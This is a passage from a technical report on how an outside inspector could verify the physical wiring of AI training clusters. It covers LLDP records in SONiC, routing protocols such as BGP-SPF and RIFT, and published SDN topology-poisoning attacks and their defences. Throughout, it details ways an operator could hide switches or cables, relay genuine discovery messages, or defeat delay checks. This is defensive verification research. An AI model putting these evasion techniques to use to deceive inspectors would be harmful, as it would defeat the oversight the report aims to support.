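lldpd and Redis hold separate copies of the neighbor record, and the switch's local display command appears to read from lldpd. In an example from Supermicro, which makes servers and switches, an administrator stops the LLDP service and then asks for the neighbor table. The switch returns an error about the missing container instead of the last known neighbors. An administrator could therefore change a neighbor's name in Redis, and outside programs would receive the false name until lldp_syncd next wrote that entry, while the local command would still display the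 true one. An inspector could catch such an edit by comparing the two copies, but an operator who modified lldpd would falsify both.

Savka (2018), in *SNMP lldpLocManAddrTable and lldpRemManAddrTable design*, proposed 16 additional fields for LLDP_ENTRY_TABLE, such as the neighbor's management address, but none holds a signature. Adding a signature field to the database would be easy, since Redis does not require a fixed list of fields. Changing lldpd to receive and check neighbors' signatures would be harder.

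### Expected neighbors, and how outside programs read the tables

The operator can store a separate list of each switch's expected neighbors in CONFIG_DB and display it with the command "show interface neighbor expected". LLDP does not fill this list. Like any wiring plan that the operator writes, it helps to find misplaced cables but not deliberately hidden ones. An empty display can also have an innocent cause, since jcaiMR (2022) reported in *fix show interface neighbor exp issue* that the command failed and printed nothing when an entry lacked an address.

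Outside programs can read the LLDP neighbors in several ways:

| Method | How the program gets the neighbors | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| SNMP | Queries standard LLDP tables | Must query repeatedly to notice changes |
| gNMI | Makes one request or subscribes to a stream of updates | The free version covers only some kinds of data |
| RESTCONF | Sends requests over HTTPS | Same gaps as gNMI, and no stream of updates |
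| SSH | Logs in and reads the output of commands | An update can change the format of the text |

SONiC's documentation describes a "dial-out" telemetry mode, in which the switch opens the connection. Leaf-07 could use it to send its records to an inspector's server without passing them through the operator's controller. The operator would then have one less place to edit the map, but would still control the switch that sent the records.

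### What Broadcom's chips do

Many switches that run SONiC contain chips from Broadcom, which sells two main families for these networks. Tomahawk chips offer the most capacity and have relatively small buffers. Jericho chips have deep buffers and can work with a third kind of chip, Ramon, to make many boxes behave like one large switch. Broadcom announced Tomahawk 6, with a capacity of 102.4 Tbit/s, in June 2025 and Jericho 4 that August.

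A switch's brand does not reliably identify the chip inside. Arista, Dell and contract makers such as Celestica all build switches around Broadcom chips, so switches from different brands can have the same chip fault. The operating system does not reliably identify the chip either. Meta (2025) describes switches with chips from Broadcom, Cisco and NVIDIA, and its FBOSS operating system runs on both the Broadcom and Cisco models.

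The operating system writes the link record, but the Broadcom chip counts the traffic on every port. These counts could help an inspector in two ways.

The simpler use is to look for cables without a record. If COUNTERS_DB shows traffic on a port but LLDP_ENTRY_TABLE has no entry for it, something unidentified is at the other end. SONiC can also read the type, vendor and part number of the module or cable in each port, so even an idle cable may be detectable.

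The counts could also expose a hidden switch that relays LLDP messages perfectly. Over an hour, the number of bytes that leaf-07 sends from port 33 should almost equal the number that spine-01 receives on port 13. If the leaf sent 100 terabytes and the spine received 107, then either a counter is wrong or 7 terabytes entered along the cable, as could happen if a hidden switch connected other GPUs to the spine. Lu and Mahajan describe a newer feature in which the chip reports its counts at millisecond intervals, so the inspector could compare the pattern of traffic as well as the total. But the reports pass through SONiC, so an operator who had modified it could make the two counts match.

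### Commercial controllers for SONiC

Several companies sell the management software that the free version of SONiC lacks. Broadcom, Dell and Asterfusion offer commercial versions with their own management tools and technical support, according to GSI. Arista's CloudVision could also collect neighbor data from SONiC switches over SNMP, using its sensor for other vendors' switches.

Aviz Networks sells management software for SONiC networks. Its *LLDP* shows a short program that connects to one switch and receives a list of its neighbors in JSON, a standard text format. A controller could repeat this on all 48 switches of the example network and match the records from the two ends of each link. The neighbor in Aviz's sample output is called "sonic", the default name of a SONiC switch. Several switches in a cluster could have this name, so the controller would need their hardware addresses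 to tell them apart.

Controllers also differ in how they handle incomplete evidence. OpenNMS's *Link Layer Discovery* describes a monitoring program that draws a link only if both devices report it. If the servers in the example network announced themselves but did not make their LLDP records available, the program could collect 3,072 link records. It would draw the 1,024 links between switches but omit the 1,024 links to servers, even though the leaves had recorded them.

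This rule keeps errors out of the drawing, but it also makes a link easier to hide. If the operator turned off LLDP receiving on leaf-07 but left sending on, a setting that Dell documents for its version of SONiC, the leaf's 32 links to spines would vanish from the drawing. The spines would still hold 32 records of these links, but an inspector would find those records only by asking for the underlying data.

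### Microsoft's in-house controller

The largest operators write their own controllers. *Innovating Network Protocol Stacks for Scalable AI Infrastructure* (Filsfils and Lu, 2026) outlines the one at Fairwater, where network cards choose the paths of packets, as in the clusters Araujo and colleagues describe. The controller writes the identifiers that make up these paths into CONFIG_DB on every switch, and another process copies them into the switch's routing software.

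Microsoft's software must have a map to work out which lists of identifiers form usable paths. The slides describe the controller as writing settings to the switches, not as reading their neighbor tables, so the map could come entirely from the network's design. The controller also need not choose a path for each flow of data. In a similar design, IETF's *SRv6 for AI Backends* (2026), no central program assigns paths to traffic. If the map does come entirely from the design, an inspector who obtained it would learn how Microsoft intended to wire the building, but would need the switches' own records to see how technicians actually wired it.

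### Meta, from central traffic control to a distributed fabric

*RDMA over Ethernet for Distributed AI Training at Meta Scale* (Gangidi, Miao and colleagues, 2024) describes clusters that Meta divided into "AI zones", each with its own leaves and spines. A third layer of switches joined the zones but had less capacity. The job scheduler therefore used each server's location in the network to divide large jobs so that as little traffic as possible crossed between zones.

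Such a scheduler could be useful evidence because the operator depends on its map. If the map put servers in the wrong zones, Meta's own training jobs would run more slowly. An operator has less reason to keep a map accurate if only inspectors use it. But the scheduler needs the positions of servers, not a list of cables, and an operator could keep a second, false copy of the map for inspectors.

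Meta also tried to control the traffic centrally. @Scale's *Traffic Engineering for AI Training Networks* (2023) announced a talk about software that spread traffic over all available paths. Meta had adopted the software because fixed routes gave inconsistent performance. In a post on its newer network design, Meta (2025) described a system that calculated each job's traffic pattern and configured the leaf switches before the job started. The system became too complex as the networks grew, and it reacted slowly to failures.

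The newer design, Disaggregated Scheduled Fabric (DSF), moves this work into the switches. Leaf switches with Jericho3-AI chips cut packets into small cells and spread them over every path through a layer of switches with Ramon3 chips. The receiving leaf reassembles the packets. The leaves share information about their neighbors directly, through a database in FBOSS. One DSF fabric can join about 18,000 GPUs, and Meta has connected five such fabrics with another layer of switches.

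DSF would complicate an inspector's work. Meta separates the "Ethernet domain", where servers and traditional protocols operate, from the "fabric domain", where the cells travel. The leaves and fabric switches appear to the rest of the network as a single switch. If LLDP ran only in the Ethernet domain, it could record the 1,024 links to servers in a DSF network the size of the example, but none of the 1,024 links between switches.

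The switches do exchange some information about those inner links. In one of Meta's examples, a leaf loses its connection to one of its two fabric switches. Information about the failure spreads from switch to switch until the leaves in another cluster halve the traffic they send to the affected leaf. Distant switches therefore hold indirect evidence of the failure, but it shows only that capacity has fallen, not which cable failed.

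Meta has since added a design called Non-Scheduled Fabric, which uses Ethernet switches with small buffers. Meta (2026) describes how an extra network layer in its Prometheus cluster joins the two designs across several data center buildings, connecting tens of thousands of GPUs. A complete map of one building would miss these connections. Meta is also changing how data moves between GPUs, and in August 2026 it released the specification for MetaRoCE, a new RDMA protocol for Ethernet (Meta, 2026).

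### Open source as evidence

Open code lets an inspector check how a switch produces its link records. The inspector could read lldp_syncd to confirm that it copies every neighbor, then build SONiC from the same code and compare the build's cryptographic fingerprint with that of the software on the switch. This comparison works only if building the same code twice produces identical files and the switch's hardware can attest to what it is running. With a closed system such as Arista's EOS, the inspector would have to rely on the vendor to review the code.

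The software on an operator's switches may not match any public release. Lu and Mahajan report that the developers needed about 20 changes to SONiC's routing software to support 512 neighbors per switch. Those changes are now public, but an operator can keep its own private. GSI notes that users of the free version have to build, test and repair it themselves. An inspector would therefore need the operator's own source code and build instructions. A review would also go out of date quickly, since developers propose about 9,900 changes to the project each month.

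Containers also make tampering harder to detect, because an operator can replace one without restarting the switch or interrupting traffic. This is convenient for repairs, but the operator could use it to install a modified LLDP container after startup, hide a cable for a month, and restore the original before an inspection. A fingerprint taken only at startup would miss the change.

Some of the relevant code is not open. An LLDP frame passes through the chip maker's driver before it reaches lldpd, and chip makers usually supply much of their software only in compiled form. An inspector would have to trust Broadcom or Cisco for this part, even if every line of SONiC were public.

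Cisco's Hyperfabric, by contrast, runs software signed by Cisco. The operator cannot modify the code, but outsiders cannot review it either. An operator that builds SONiC itself would normally also sign it, and an inspector would learn little from that signature. A vendor such as Dell could instead sign its commercial version, or an independent body could build and sign a public release.

Since LLDP has its own container, an inspector could ask to control only that container and let the operator change the rest. The inspector would build and sign the container, and the switch would have to prove that it was running this version. An administrator could still edit the database after the container had written to it, so the container would have to sign each link record before storing it, using a key that the switch's hardware protected from the administrator.

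## BGP, BGP-SPF and RIFT: what routing protocols know of the wiring

A switch can learn from LLDP the name of the device at the other end of a cable, but not how to reach a server several racks away. To find routes, switches run a routing protocol, through which they share which addresses they can reach. Some routing protocols also give the switches a map of the links, and one of them, RIFT, lets each switch sign the part of the map it contributes.

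Such a map has an advantage over a controller's database, because the network needs it to forward traffic. If the operator leaves a cable out of the map, the switches will not send traffic over it unless someone sets up a route by hand. But the map covers only links that take part in the routing protocol, so it shows the logical topology and may miss physical cables.

### What a switch learns from plain BGP

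The Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) connects the separate networks that make up the Internet, and many data centers also use it between their own switches. According to Clad's *IP Fast Reroute for AI/ML Fabrics* (2026), the backend networks of AI clusters typically use no other routing protocol. In a common design, from Lapukhov's *Use of BGP for Routing in Large-Scale Data Centers* (2016), each cable between two switches carries its own BGP session. The switches in the top layer share one identifying number, and each leaf switch has its own.

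Consider two leaves and two spines from the example network, leaf-07, leaf-20, spine-01 and spine-02. Two cables join each leaf to each spine, which makes eight in total. Suppose the spines use the number 65534 and leaf-20 uses 65020. Leaf-20 announces the address range of its servers to both spines. Each spine chooses its best route, adds its own number and passes the result on, so leaf-07 ends up with four routes:

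| Port on leaf-07 | Neighbor | Address range | Path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33 | spine-01 | 10.0.20.0/24 | 65534, 65020 |
| 34 | spine-01 | 10.0.20.0/24 | 65534, 65020 |
| 35 | spine-02 | 10.0.20.0/24 | 65534, 65020 |
| 36 | spine-02 | 10.0.20.0/24 | 65534, 65020 |

Leaf-07 can use any of these ports to reach the servers, but it has no list of the four cables between the spines and leaf-20. If a technician unplugged one of the two cables from spine-02 to leaf-20, spine-02 would use the other, and the table on leaf-07 would not change. Lapukhov counts this as an advantage because a local failure does not trigger updates across the whole network. If the technician unplugged both cables, the last two rows would disappear, but leaf-07 would have no information about the cause.

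In the full network of 1,024 GPUs, leaf-07 would have direct information about only 32 of the 1,024 cables between switches. The cables' addresses could give more evidence of the wiring, but Lapukhov recommends either keeping them out of BGP or combining them into blocks to save space in the switches' forwarding tables.

An inspector could still collect the list of sessions from all 48 switches and match the two ends of each session, as a controller does with LLDP records. A session is slightly better evidence than an LLDP record because it requires messages in both directions, but an administrator assigns the numbers that identify the neighbor.

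### BGP-SPF: the same link database on every switch

BGP-SPF is a variant of BGP that calculates routes from a shared list of links. SPF stands for "shortest path first". The IETF published it as RFC 9815 in July 2025. In the design that Patel, Lindem and colleagues (2025) describe in *BGP Link State (BGP-LS) Shortest Path First (SPF) Routing*, a link enters the map as follows:

1. Leaf-07 and spine-01 establish that a link between them works. Each creates a link advertisement, which contains the identifiers of both switches, the addresses of both ends, a cost and a sequence number.
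2. The switches pass new advertisements on to their neighbors immediately, before they calculate any routes. The sequence number shows which version is the latest.
3. Each switch stores the advertisements in its link database.
4. Each switch calculates the shortest paths from itself to all the others, using only links that both ends advertise.

With two leaves and two spines, all four switches would hold the same 16 link advertisements, two for each cable. Leaf-07 would now have a record of the cables between the spines and leaf-20. The full example would have 2,048 advertisements from 48 switches.

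A management tool can rebuild the topology from these advertisements, as Patel, Lindem and colleagues point out in *Usage and Applicability of BGP Link State (BGP-LS) Shortest Path First (SPF)*, a guide for data centers. An inspector's computer with a BGP session to a single switch should receive the whole database, so the inspector would not need access to the operator's controller or a login on every switch. BGP-SPF also has a status for devices that take part in the topology but carry no traffic for others, which would suit the inspector's computer.

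The operator could filter what this computer receives. Patel and colleagues warn that filters leave switches with different databases and can cause routing errors, but a filter on the inspector's session alone would not cause these errors, so the operator would have little reason to avoid it. The inspector could connect at several places and compare the results, but the operator could apply the same filter at each.

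### What BGP-SPF leaves out

BGP-SPF allows three arrangements of sessions, and they differ in how a switch determines that a link exists.

| Where the sessions run | Sessions between switches in the example network | How a switch determines that a link exists |
|---|---|---|
| On every cable | 1,024 | The session on that cable is up |
| Between each pair of connected switches | 512 | Another protocol finds and tests the link |
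| Between each switch and two controllers | 96, all with the controllers | Another protocol finds and tests the link |

Patel and colleagues recommend the second arrangement over the first because it needs fewer sessions when several cables join the same two switches. But it provides weaker evidence of the wiring, since the session doesn't depend on a particular cable. Slides from the IETF (2025) show that the working group had not yet agreed how BGP-SPF switches should discover their neighbors. If an operator uses ordinary LLDP for this, LLDP's false names can end up in the link database.

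The database can also contain fewer links than there are cables, because operators often bundle parallel cables into one logical link. If the operator of the example network bundled the two cables between each leaf and spine, the BGP-SPF database would list 512 links instead of 1,024. Removing one cable from a bundle would not remove the link from the database.

Some links have no addresses, so the switches identify them by a number at each end. If a switch does not have the number for the far end, it advertises zero, which matches any number. If the switches advertise two cables between leaf-07 and spine-01 this way, the map could show both links but not which leaf port connects to which spine port.

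The 1,024 server cables would be missing too, unless the servers also ran BGP-SPF. The operator could hide a cable by leaving BGP-SPF off at both ends and setting up static routes over it. A switch can also advertise a link as unreachable while the cable still works.

The advertisements can also contain false entries, since they carry no signatures. Patel and colleagues recommend authenticating the sessions with TCP-AO, in which the two ends share a secret key. This protects each advertisement between neighbors, but a compromised switch can alter it before passing it on. If leaf-07 receives a newer advertisement in its own name, it sends a replacement with a higher sequence number, and it should log an error if another switch is the source. These responses help against an intruder who controls one switch, but not against an operator who controls all 48.

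BGPsec is a BGP extension that signs routes. Patel and colleagues leave it out because it is meant for routing between networks, while BGP-SPF usually runs within a single organization. An outside inspector of an AI cluster needs the kind of proof that signed routes provide, even if the organization running the cluster does not.

### RIFT: link information flows to the top

RIFT stands for "Routing in Fat Trees", and "fat tree" is another name for the leaf-and-spine layout. The IETF published it as RFC 9692 in April 2025. In *RIFT*, Przygienda, Head and colleagues call the direction toward the top of the network "north" and the direction toward the leaves "south". Detailed link information flows north. The upper switches normally send a default route south, which the lower switches use to send upward any traffic without a more specific route.

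In RIFT, neighboring switches send each other hello messages, once a second by default. Each message contains the sender's identifier and its number for the link. After a switch receives a hello from its neighbor, it adds the neighbor's identifier and link number to its own hellos. The link enters the map only after both ends have done this. If the hellos stop, the link expires after three seconds by default, compared with 121 seconds for an LLDP record. Each switch then lists its neighbors in a node record and sends it north.

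*Routing in Fat Trees (RIFT) Applicability and Operational Considerations* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses an example network with two top switches, four spines and four leaves, connected by 16 cables. The spines and leaves form two groups. Each top switch has information about all 16 cables. A leaf keeps only its own records and those that the two spines above it send down to it. The eight cables attached to those spines could be worked out from these records, but none of the cabling in the other group could.

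The difference is smaller in a two-layer network. In the 1,024-GPU example, each of the 16 spines could list all 1,024 cables between switches, but each leaf could work out the same list from the spines' records because it connects to every spine. The server cables would appear only if the servers ran RIFT, which its designers intend to allow.

In a larger cluster, an inspector's computer would have to connect at the top of the network to receive the whole map. Przygienda and colleagues warn that an intruder could get the same map by claiming to be at the highest level, and they recommend authentication where this is a risk.

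### How RIFT detects a misplaced cable

RIFT can work out each switch's level automatically. In Wei and colleagues' example, an administrator marks the top switches, which are at level 2. Every other switch places itself one level below the highest neighbor that it hears from, so the spines are at level 1 and the leaves at level 0. Suppose a technician then runs a cable from a leaf called Leaf112 directly to the top switch ToF22, bypassing the spines:

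1. Leaf112 receives a greeting from a level 2 switch and moves itself up to level 1.
2. Leaf112 is now on the same level as its two spines, Spine111 and Spine112.
3. A fat tree normally has no links within a level, so Leaf112 can report its cables to the two spines as miscabled, unless the software allows such links.

The alarm is useful, but it flags the two correct cables instead of the new one. An administrator can prevent Leaf112 from moving up by configuring it as a leaf. Node records have a field for miscabled links, so reports of the problem can also reach the top switches.

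In a second example from Wei and colleagues, a cable joins a leaf in one group to a spine in the other. RIFT detects that the groups differ and does not use the link. The case resembles an unreported cable between two clusters that are supposed to be separate. But an operator who wanted to use the cable could give both switches the same group number, or turn RIFT off on the two ports and set up fixed routes.

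By default, RIFT does not detect two plugs swapped between ports of the same leaf, because both cables still join a leaf to a spine. An operator can add a check that compares the identifiers and port numbers in the greetings with a wiring plan, or give each pair of ports its own key so that a switch rejects greetings from the wrong port. For the cables between switches in the example network, this would take 1,024 keys, compared with 512 for one key per pair of switches. A single key for the whole fabric would be simplest but would not detect any misplaced cable.

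### The security envelope and its two fingerprints

Each RIFT message is sent in an envelope with room for an outer fingerprint. Topology records, including the node records, can carry a second one, the origin fingerprint. Either fingerprint can be a code calculated with a shared secret or a digital signature.

| | Outer fingerprint | Origin fingerprint |
|---|---|---|
| Created by | The switch that sends the message over this link | The switch that wrote the record |
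| Checked by | The switch at the other end of the link | Any switch with the right key that receives the record |
| Covers | The nonces, the record's remaining lifetime and the rest of the message | The record itself |

Suppose leaf-07 in a three-layer network writes a node record, adds an origin fingerprint, and then adds an outer fingerprint for the link to spine-01. Spine-01 checks the outer fingerprint and replaces it with one for the link to the top switch, but leaves the origin fingerprint unchanged. The top switch can then check the origin fingerprint to detect whether spine-01 altered the record.

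The nonces are two 16-bit numbers that protect against replay, in which someone records a message and sends it again later. Each switch chooses one number and repeats the one it received from its neighbor. An old message will normally contain outdated numbers, so the receiver will reject it.

To save computation, switches do not change the nonces with every message, but they must change them at least every 300 seconds. They accept a nonce up to five steps away from the current one, so at the slowest rate a recorded message could remain usable for about 25 minutes. The specification calls them "weak" nonces for this reason. The origin fingerprint does not cover the nonces, so it can still be valid on a year-old record.

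### Whether an outsider could verify an origin fingerprint

RIFT's initial list of algorithms has four entries, of two types.

| Allowed algorithms | Keys | Could an outsider verify who wrote the record? |
|---|---|---|
| HMAC-SHA256 and HMAC-SHA512 | One shared secret | No, because anyone who can check the fingerprint can also forge it |
| RSA signatures with SHA-256 or SHA-512 | A private key to sign and a public key to check | Yes, with the right public key |

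The only algorithm that RIFT software must support is HMAC-SHA256, and even that can be off by default. A network can therefore comply with the standard while producing no fingerprints, or only fingerprints that are useless to an outsider. Przygienda and colleagues recommend RSA where the operator needs to confirm where a record came from and each switch protects its private key.

If an operator used RSA for the origin fingerprints, the result would be close to the signed link records that an inspector needs. Leaf-07's node record can list each neighbor's identifier and the link numbers at both ends. One signature covers the whole list, so the operator could not delete a link from a saved record without invalidating the signature. In the example network, 48 signatures could cover all 2,048 link records for the cables between switches. However, a switch may split its neighbors among several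 node records, and the operator could withhold one of them.

RIFT also provides no trust anchor for checking these signatures. It does not specify how switches get their keys, so an operator could create a key for a switch that does not exist and sign records with it.

The operator also controls the clock that dates each record. To check that a record is recent, an inspector could choose a random number and ask the operator to put it in every switch's name, an optional field in the signed node record. The operator could still make a switch sign a false list of neighbors.

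The hop count in RIFT messages would not expose a hidden switch either, because an ordinary Ethernet switch forwards packets without changing it. The count must be 1 or 255 on arrival, which helps exclude messages that have passed through a router.

### Which of these protocols AI clusters use

BGP is the most common of the three, but the operators of some of the largest AI clusters have removed it from the network between GPUs. Filsfils, Camarillo and colleagues report in *SRv6 for Deterministic Path Placement in AI Backends* (2026) that OpenAI, Microsoft and Oracle turn off dynamic routing in the switches of these training networks, some of which join more than 100,000 GPUs. After a failure, BGP typically takes from tens of milliseconds to nearly a second to find new routes across a large data center. In the newer design, the network card that sends the data chooses another path within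 microseconds.

An inspector would find no BGP sessions or link database in that network, but the network cards hold topology information that the operator's management software sends them when the cluster starts up. The inspector could compare this information with the operator's map, although the operator could leave the same cable out of both.

There is little evidence that any AI cluster uses BGP-SPF or RIFT. Implementations of RIFT exist, but neither Clad nor Filsfils and colleagues mention either protocol in their accounts of AI networks. Both standards date from 2025, so operators have had little time to adopt the final versions.

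BGP-LS, an older extension that reports links without changing how BGP chooses routes, may be a more realistic source of a wiring map. Clad suggests adding it to networks that use only BGP, because switches need the complete topology to calculate routes around distant failures. The aim is to redirect traffic within 100 microseconds, so operators could have a commercial reason to collect the link information. Clad reports that operators route between clusters with either BGP or a protocol such as IS-IS, which already gives every participating switch the full link database.

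## Experiments in which network controllers accepted false links

Since 2015, security researchers have repeatedly made network controllers add nonexistent links to their maps. Most of these experiments used software-defined networking (SDN), in which a central controller tells every switch how to forward traffic. Their main result, which also matters for AI clusters, is that a secret code on a discovery message can stop an attacker from forging the message but not from carrying a genuine one to the wrong place.

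### How a central controller infers a link

In SDN, the controller sends each switch a list of forwarding rules, usually through a protocol called OpenFlow. A switch normally returns any packet that matches no rule to the controller. The controller also writes the LLDP messages, so the switches need no LLDP program of their own. If the example network of 1,024 GPUs worked this way, the controller would find the cable between leaf-07 and spine-01 as follows:

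1. The controller writes an LLDP message that names port 33 of leaf-07. It sends the message to leaf-07 with an instruction to transmit it from that port.
2. The message crosses the cable and arrives at port 13 of spine-01.
3. Spine-01 has no rule for forwarding the message, so it returns the message to the controller and reports the port where it arrived.
4. The controller records a link from port 33 of leaf-07 to port 13 of spine-01.

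In most AI networks, by contrast, each switch writes its own LLDP messages and stores the ones it receives, and the controller collects the stored records. Both designs have the same weakness. They take the start of the link from the text of the message and the end from the switch that received it, and neither detail shows what the message passed through on the way.

### Four kinds of false link

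In *Rethinking Software-Defined Networking Link Discovery with Dynamic Randomization*, Chen, Taylor and colleagues (2026) divide false links into four kinds and compare the defenses against them. One common defense is a code calculated from the message and a secret key. Another is to measure how long the message took to arrive.

| Kind of false link | What happens | Does a keyed code stop it? | Does a delay check detect it? |
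|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofed | An attacker invents a discovery message, or a switch falsely reports that it received one | Yes if the attacker controls a server, no if the attacker controls a switch | Yes |
| Replayed | An attacker saves a genuine message and sends it later from another place | Yes, if the code changes over time | Yes |
| Relayed | A switch passes a genuine message on to another switch | No | No |
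| Caused by altered forwarding rules | A program that can change the rules makes a switch forward the message instead of returning it | No | No |

The team examined five open-source controllers (Floodlight, OpenDaylight, ONOS, POX and Ryu) and ten discovery protocols, and found that each was vulnerable to at least one of the four kinds. None of the controllers could stop the last two kinds on its own.

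### TopoGuard, the first defense

Hong, Xu and colleagues described both forged and relayed links in *Poisoning Network Visibility in Software-Defined Networks* (2015), assuming an attacker who controlled some servers but no switches. They listed eight controllers as vulnerable. These controllers did not check whether LLDP messages were genuine, and they accepted messages that had passed through a server.

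The team's defense, TopoGuard, extends Floodlight with one check for each weakness. The controller adds a keyed code to every LLDP message and verifies the code when the message returns. It also labels each port as leading to a server or a switch, and raises an alarm if an LLDP message arrives from a server's port.

Both checks added little processing time. TopoGuard added 0.02 milliseconds per LLDP message. The keyed code increased the time to write a message by 2.92 percent and the time to verify one by 1.64 percent.

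The keyed code is also easy to manage in SDN, because the controller both writes and verifies the messages, so no other device needs the key. If the 48 switches in the example network sent their own messages, they would have to share keys, which would create the same risk of forgery as in RIFT. Public-key signatures avoid this problem. *Mitigation of LLDP Topological Poisoning Attack in SDN Environments Using Mininet Emulator*, by Spina, Tropea and De Rango, considers both signatures and keyed codes.

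### Why a genuine message can support a false link

TopoGuard relied on the port labels to stop relays. It cleared a port's label whenever the port went down, because an administrator might unplug a server and connect a switch in its place. Three years later, Skowyra, Xu and colleagues found in *Effective Topology Tampering Attacks and Defenses in Software-Defined Networks* that an attacker could get past the labels by triggering this reset from a server.

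In one test, two servers under the attacker's control passed LLDP messages to each other over a separate wireless network. Floodlight recorded a nonexistent link between two switches, then chose a route through it. TopoGuard raised no alarm.

The keyed code did not help because the messages were genuine. Suppose an attacker captures the message that names port 33 of leaf-07 and delivers it, unchanged, to a port on spine-05. The code is as valid there as it would have been at spine-01. *sOFTDP* (Azzouni, Boutaba and colleagues, 2017) concludes that even a code that changes over time does not prevent this. A longer key or a signature from a chip inside leaf-07 would not prevent it either, because such a code or signature can show who wrote the message and that nobody altered it, but not how it traveled.

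The same weakness would let an operator hide a switch in the cable between leaf-07 and spine-01. The map would omit the switch even if all 4,096 link records in the example network had valid signatures.

A relay would also defeat the simplest completeness check, which is to look for ports without a link record. Port 33 would appear to lead to spine-01, as planned, while also carrying traffic to GPUs missing from the map.

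The experiments give mixed evidence on whether traffic counts can expose such a false link. Skowyra and colleagues also tested SPHINX, a defense that compares the counts reported by different switches. It raised no alarm because the relay passed on everything it received, so the counts at the two ends agreed. SPHINX also accepted any new link and reacted only to changes in existing ones. However, the team tested its own version of SPHINX because it could not obtain the original program. In their 2026 comparison, Chen and colleagues credit SPHINX with detecting relays by switches.

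### Measuring the delay

Skowyra and colleagues developed TopoGuard+ to defend against their own attack. The controller puts an encrypted departure time in each LLDP message. When the message returns, the controller calculates the total travel time and subtracts the delays between itself and the two switches to estimate the delay on the link.

The controller then compares the estimated delay with earlier measurements from the whole network. It finds the lower quartile (the value that a quarter of the measurements fall below) and the upper quartile (the value that a quarter exceed). It raises an alarm if the estimated delay exceeds the upper quartile by more than three times the difference between the quartiles.

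The team tested this with Floodlight on an emulated network, in which software imitates the switches and cables. Each genuine link had a delay of 5 milliseconds, and the attacker's separate channel had one of 10. After the controller had started up and its measurements had settled, the false links took 22 milliseconds, above the threshold of 14, and TopoGuard+ detected all of them. A second check detected attackers who reset a port label while a discovery message was in transit.

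With TopoGuard+, the controller took 0.134 milliseconds longer to write each message and 0.299 milliseconds longer to process each one it received. In the example network, the controller would write 3,072 messages per round, one for each switch port, and receive 2,048 back from the links between switches. The extra work would take about one second per round, or 7 percent of one processor core at Floodlight's interval of 15 seconds.

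False alarms are a greater concern. Some measurements of genuine links reached 12 milliseconds, and the team acknowledged that such bursts could trigger an alarm. Floodlight keeps a link for 35 seconds after the last accepted message, so it would remove a genuine link from the map only after several bursts in a row.

*Link Latency Attack in Software-Defined Networks* (Soltani, Shojafar and colleagues, 2021) reports an attack that also evades the delay check, adding a false link despite both TopoGuard and TopoGuard+.

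### Whether delay could reveal a hidden switch in a data center

Light takes about 5 nanoseconds to travel one meter in optical fiber. The 5-millisecond links in the test therefore had the same delay as 1,000 kilometers of fiber, while the cables in an AI cluster are usually tens of meters long. The test shows that the method can work against a slow relay, but provides little evidence of whether it would work against a switch hidden in the same building.

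Araujo and colleagues found that messages on a cluster with NVIDIA equipment took 1.45 microseconds longer when they crossed a spine and a second leaf, or roughly 0.7 microseconds for each additional switch and its cable. If 40 meters of cable account for 0.2 microseconds of that 0.7, the switch adds about 0.5 microseconds.

| Source of delay or error | Time | Fiber with the same delay |
|---|---|---|
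| Difference of 50 nanoseconds between two clocks | 50 ns | 10 m |
| Cable of 50 meters | 250 ns | 50 m |
| Ordinary switch hidden in the cable | About 500 ns | 100 m |
| Genuine link in the TopoGuard+ test | 5 ms | 1,000 km |
| Delay that a relay could have added in that test without an alarm | Up to 9 ms | 1,800 km |

Clocks can be synchronized closely enough to measure a difference of 500 nanoseconds. Google Cloud describes Firefly, which synchronizes clocks on ordinary data center hardware. Bastiaan (2026), in *Making perfectly predictable, AI-ready networking*, puts its error at tens of nanoseconds across thousands of machines. *Nanosecond Precision Time Synchronization for Optical Data Center Networks* (2024) presents a system with nanosecond precision for networks that use optical switches.

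Measuring the delay in both directions can cancel the difference between the clocks. If the true delay is *d* and the clock on spine-01 is ahead by *e*, the delay appears to be *d* + *e* from leaf-07 to spine-01 and *d* − *e* in the other direction, so the average is *d*. The port hardware would have to record the times, because a software timing error of only 10 microseconds corresponds to 2 kilometers of fiber.

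The outlier rule in TopoGuard+ would still miss a hidden switch in a typical building, because genuine cables differ too much in length. Suppose the cables between leaves and spines range evenly from 10 to 100 meters. Their delays then range from 50 to 500 nanoseconds, with lower and upper quartiles of 162.5 and 387.5. The alarm threshold would be 387.5 + 3 × 225 = 1,062.5 nanoseconds. A hidden switch in the longest cable would raise its delay to about 1,000 nanoseconds, below the threshold.

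An inspector would do better to compare each cable's delay with an earlier measurement of the same cable. A jump of 500 nanoseconds would be easy to see, but the inspector would need to know that nothing was hidden on the cable when it was first measured. The operator could install the switch before that measurement and report 50 meters of fiber as 150. To rule this out, someone would have to follow the cable or measure its length independently.

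The operator could also use a faster relay. Skowyra and colleagues excluded relays built entirely in hardware from their claims, and Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that switches forward packets too quickly for delay checks to detect. Precise timing in the ports could detect an ordinary switch, but perhaps not a device that repeats the signal without storing whole packets. If such a device added 20 nanoseconds, the operator could hide this delay by shortening the cable by 4 meters.

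Finally, the operator controls the equipment that reports the times, so software on leaf-07 could subtract 500 nanoseconds from every measurement of port 33. The delay is useful evidence only if hardware that the operator cannot alter records and signs it.

### Marionette and altered forwarding rules

In *Manipulating OpenFlow Link Discovery Packet Forwarding for Topology Poisoning*, Chen, La Porta and colleagues (2024) created false links with an attack called Marionette. The attack assumes that the attacker controls an application on the controller, or one of several cooperating controllers, but no server or switch. Such an application or controller can normally change the switches' forwarding rules.

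Suppose switch C sits between switches A and B. C should return A's discovery message to the controller, but a new rule makes it forward the message to B, which returns it instead. The controller then records a direct link between A and B. Ordinary traffic still passes through C, where an attacker could copy it.

All five controllers the team tested (Floodlight, OpenDaylight, ONOS, POX and Ryu) accepted the false links. Floodlight and OpenDaylight verified a code on each LLDP message, but the altered rules left the messages unchanged. In a test with a group of three ONOS controllers, a malicious controller replaced one of them, and two switches swapped positions on the controllers' shared map. The attack also succeeded completely against nine discovery protocols and partly against a tenth, sOFTDP, which Azzouni and colleagues had designed.

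Marionette can also use machine learning to find the false map that best serves the attacker. On a network of 36 switches and 48 links, the goal was to draw more traffic through one switch. That switch originally carried 52 of 120 traffic flows, and the controller sent up to 32 more through it after accepting the false map.

The false map was more than 90 percent similar to the real one. Every switch kept the same number of links, so an inspector who only counted the links on each switch would have found nothing wrong.

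### Randomized discovery

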